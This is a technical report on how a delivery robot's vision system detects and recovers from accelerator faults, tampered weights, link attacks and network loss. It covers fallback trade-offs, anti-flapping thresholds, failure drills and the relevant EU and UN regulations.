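| No reliable model | Go to a safe stopping place using the distance sensor | Call the operator | 8 seconds from the middle of an 8 m road | A model passes its test and the operator approves |

In local mode, the robot drives slowly and gives every frame to the small model straight away, without waiting 200 ms for the server.

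### Three faults from alarm to recovery

Suppose one bit of a multiplier in the accelerator is stuck at 1. The Head finishes after 40 ms and its matrix checksum fails. A second run ends at 80 ms with the same mismatch, so the robot gives the saved frame to the small model, which returns a label before 130 ms. The robot slows down and hashes the weights. The hash matches the expected value, which makes an intruder less likely, so the robot starts sending whole frames to the server and uses the small model when the server's answer is late.

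The main processor and the accelerator produce different results for the saved frame, and the known-answer test still fails after a reload and a restart of the accelerator. If every failed checksum points to the same column, the robot switches that column off and repeats the test. If the test passes, the robot returns to normal operation, though the Head runs slightly slower. Otherwise, the robot finishes the delivery in cloud fallback and then has its accelerator replaced.

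A rejected tag calls for a smaller response at first. The server discards the map and closes the connection, and the robot labels that frame itself and reconnects. If the next 100 maps pass, the robot only logs the event. After a second rejection, it enters local mode and tries another network, such as mobile data instead of Wi-Fi. Switching networks also helps to find the cause, because if tags fail on both, a memory fault on the robot or a mismatched key is more likely than an attacker on one of the links.

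An altered weight file is the most serious of these cases. Suppose the file fails its hash check and differs from the clean copy in hundreds of weights. The intruder could also have replaced the small model and taken control of the camera software, so neither fallback is safe. The robot uses the distance-sensor rule, which runs on a separate processor, to reach the pavement. The server stops relying on the robot's data, and the operator takes over the recovery.

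### Choosing between the fallbacks

When only the accelerator is faulty, the robot can use the cloud, the local model or both. Assume that the cloud model is 80% accurate and answers on time for 90% of frames, and that the local model is 70% accurate and always on time. If the robot uses the local model only when the cloud is late, the share of correct labels is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 79%.

| Fallback | Correct label | Wrong label | No label in time |
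| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud alone | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Local alone | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Cloud, then local if late | 79% | 21% | 0% |

If late answers count as wrong, the cloud model alone beats the local model alone only when more than 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% of its answers arrive on time. Using both is better than using either alone, but it produces slightly more wrong labels than the cloud model alone, because the local model mislabels some frames that would otherwise have no label. A missing label can be safer than a wrong one if the robot brakes when it has no label.

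The averages also don't show when the late answers occur. If they all occur in one network dead spot, a robot that relies only on the cloud has no labels for six minutes in an hour.

The local model's benefit disappears if it runs on the faulty accelerator. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) calls this a common cause failure. If the local model can't run at all, using both gives the same 72% as the cloud alone. If it runs but is right only 3% of the time, like the collapsed networks on the Neural Compute Stick, the total is 72.3% and nearly 28% of labels are wrong. This is worse than having no backup because the robot would act on the extra wrong labels instead of braking.

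The best design also depends on which failures the comparison includes. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* scores three designs for its roadside unit from 0 to 1. In this example, the formula simplifies to

score = 0.4 + 0.6 × R × 0.5 / (0.5 + t),

where R is the share of the expected disturbance that the design can tolerate and t is its recovery time in seconds.

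| Design | Link loss only | Link loss, sensor noise and model drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Local only | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Cloud with local fallback | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The values are illustrative, and the combined design's score is too generous. The paper defines recovery time from the start of the disturbance, but its 50 ms figure covers only the switch after detection. Adding the 1.5 seconds that detection took over Wi-Fi in the Jetson tests reduces the score from 0.945 to about 0.55. The combined design also keeps its high score in the last column only because the cloud model can compensate for noise and drift. If the link fails at the same time, it depends on the same fragile local model as the local-only design.

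### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Encrypting the link doesn't help if the chip is faulty. The robot already encrypts its maps, so an operator who wrongly blamed the link would replace the keys and switch to the local model. The effect of this mistake depends on where the local model runs. With the assumed figures, 70% of labels would be correct instead of 79% if it runs on the main processor, but accuracy could fall to about 3% if it runs on the faulty accelerator.

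| True cause | Mistaken diagnosis | Likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty accelerator | Tampering on the link | 9 points of accuracy, or about 76 if the backup shares the accelerator |
| Tampering on the link | Faulty accelerator | More late answers, or exposed images and forged labels if the link has no authenticated encryption |
| Accidental bit flip | Attack on the model | One robot out of service while the operator investigates |
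| Attack on the model | Accidental bit flip | An intruder stays on the robot and can repeat the attack |
| Software error | Faulty accelerator | A new chip that fails in the same way |

When weights have changed and the evidence is unclear, it makes sense to suspect an attack. Neutrons would cause an estimated 1.5 failures a year across 10,000 robots. Even if all of these were flipped weights and the operator took each affected robot out of service for a day, the fleet would lose only 1.5 robot-days of work a year. This policy wouldn't work with a detector that raises as many false alarms as BARE-AI, whose 17 to 25 a minute would keep every robot out of service permanently.

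If the diagnosis is unknown, the small model on the main processor is the best first choice because it needs neither the accelerator nor the link. Adding the server could recover up to 9 points, but only if the link and server are sound, which the robot has not yet confirmed.

### Switching back without flapping

A robot that returns to normal operation as soon as one test passes may fail again within seconds. Rapid switching, often called flapping, makes the robot's speed and labels erratic and can overload the server with reconnections.

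Suppose 90% of labels arrive on time on average, and the robot measures the on-time rate over separate blocks of 100 frames, each lasting 10 seconds. If it enters local mode when the rate is below 87.5% and leaves when the rate is above 87.5%, about 20% of blocks would fall below the threshold by chance, and the robot would change mode about 114 times an hour. If it instead enters local mode below 80% and leaves only at 95% or more, it would change mode about once every 1.7 hours. These figures assume that delays are independent, whereas real delays cluster, so the actual figures would differ. A gap between the two thresholds should still reduce switching.

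In local mode, the robot has to keep sending test maps to measure the link, without acting on the labels it gets back. It should also stay in local mode for at least a minute, and longer each time it has to switch back to it.

Hardware faults need a different condition. If a fault is active at random 10% of the time, the model must pass 44 known-answer tests in a row to bring the chance of missing the fault below 1%. If the fault is active only 1% of the time, the model must pass 459. At one test a second, 459 tests take less than eight minutes, so the robot can run them while its fallback labels the frames. The tests should also recreate the temperature and load at which the fault appeared.

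### Forcing the robot into its weaker mode

An attacker who can't break the encryption can still use the policy against the robot. Jamming the link or altering one bit in two maps forces the robot into local mode. If the attacker has copied the small model from a stolen robot and prepared a poster that misleads it, losing the stronger model matters much more than losing accuracy on ordinary frames.

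Long waiting times make it easier for an attacker to keep the device in local mode by jamming the network. If 21 late labels in a block of 100 trigger local mode, about two seconds of jamming keeps the device there for at least a minute. If the wait doubles after each relapse up to 16 minutes, the same two seconds eventually keeps it there for 16 minutes. Limiting the wait to a few minutes is a reasonable compromise, as is trying a second network before the wait ends.

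An attacker can also disable the accelerator with an electromagnetic pulse, which makes the robot send whole camera frames to the server and reduces privacy. Repeated damage to the weights could take many robots out of service, so the operator should look for clusters of alarms in one place.

The best protection is to make the weaker mode safe enough that an attacker gains little by forcing the robot into it. In local mode, the robot should drive slowly, avoid starting road crossings and rely on the distance sensor near people. It should never turn off encryption or signature checks to restore service, and it should accept remote commands to change mode only if they have a valid authentication tag and a new message number. The operator should test the small model against crafted images as thoroughly as the main one.

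### Failure drills

A drill should cover the whole sequence from detection to the return of normal service, because a detector and a fallback that each work alone can still fail when used together. The operator needs to separately record the detection time, the recovery time and the time until normal service returns.

| Drill | How to create the failure | The robot passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
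| Accelerator fault | Force one bit in a column's sums to 1 | The small model labels the same frame within 250 ms |
| Altered weights | Flip one bit, then replace the whole file | It reloads after the first change and stops safely after the second |
| Altered message | Change one bit of a map, replay an old map, forge a label | It never acts on a label from a rejected message |
| Slow link | Add delay in steps of 25 ms, then packet loss | It enters local mode at the intended threshold and doesn't flap |
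| Disconnected network | Switch off the radio during a simulated road crossing | It keeps producing labels and reaches the pavement |
| Faulty accelerator and no link | Combine both failures | The small model works without either |
| Altered weights and no link | Combine both failures | It stops safely without calling the server |
| Failure during recovery | Cut the power while it reloads the model | It starts from a signed copy |

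*Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* describes an inexpensive test bench with three Raspberry Pi 5 computers. Linux's traffic-control tool adds 200 ms of delay and 5% packet loss, while other programs load the processor and stop services. The paper leaves the tests to later work, and the bench doesn't include hardware faults or altered messages. On the robot, an extra 200 ms would make nearly every label late, so the drill raises the delay in steps.

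The policy has ten known causes or conditions besides "unknown", which makes 45 possible pairs. The operator can start by testing the pairs that disable two fallbacks at once. Repeating a drill gives a better estimate of its failure rate. If the robot passes 300 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, but after only ten clean runs it could still be 25%.

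Some problems appear only when many devices are affected at once. Disconnecting 100 robots at the same time at a depot would show whether the server and the remote staff can handle the surge.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one option but is not explicitly required. Systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, with measures against crafted inputs where appropriate. The article sets no time limit for recovery. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and it would be sensible to include each fallback's accuracy.

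These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. It also moved machinery, which probably includes delivery robots, to a part of Annex I where Article 15 no longer applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules. These must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text of the change given in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, and they cover only high-risk systems. The robot's classifier would count as a safety component because its failure could endanger people, but high-risk status also depends on whether the robot needs an outside safety assessment.

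*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which governs machinery from January 2027, includes safety requirements covering protection against corruption, the reliability of control systems, and the failure of power or a communication network. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that these requirements apply in full even though AI in machinery has no harmonised standards yet.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network. The text adopted in 2024 requires manufacturers to protect data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and to keep essential functions available after an incident. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. An altered weight file could trigger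 that duty, so the robot's operator should tell the manufacturer about one quickly.

The automotive rules probably don't apply to the robot, but they are useful models. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles in series production. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping in cars, buses and vans, and requires the system to "manage all situations including failures". After a severe failure, the vehicle must automatically carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk in traffic, much as the robot moves to the pavement.

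A newer UN regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving more broadly. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles' performance on the road. The regulation applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Delivery robots may need their own category in future, according to a June 2026 status report summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).
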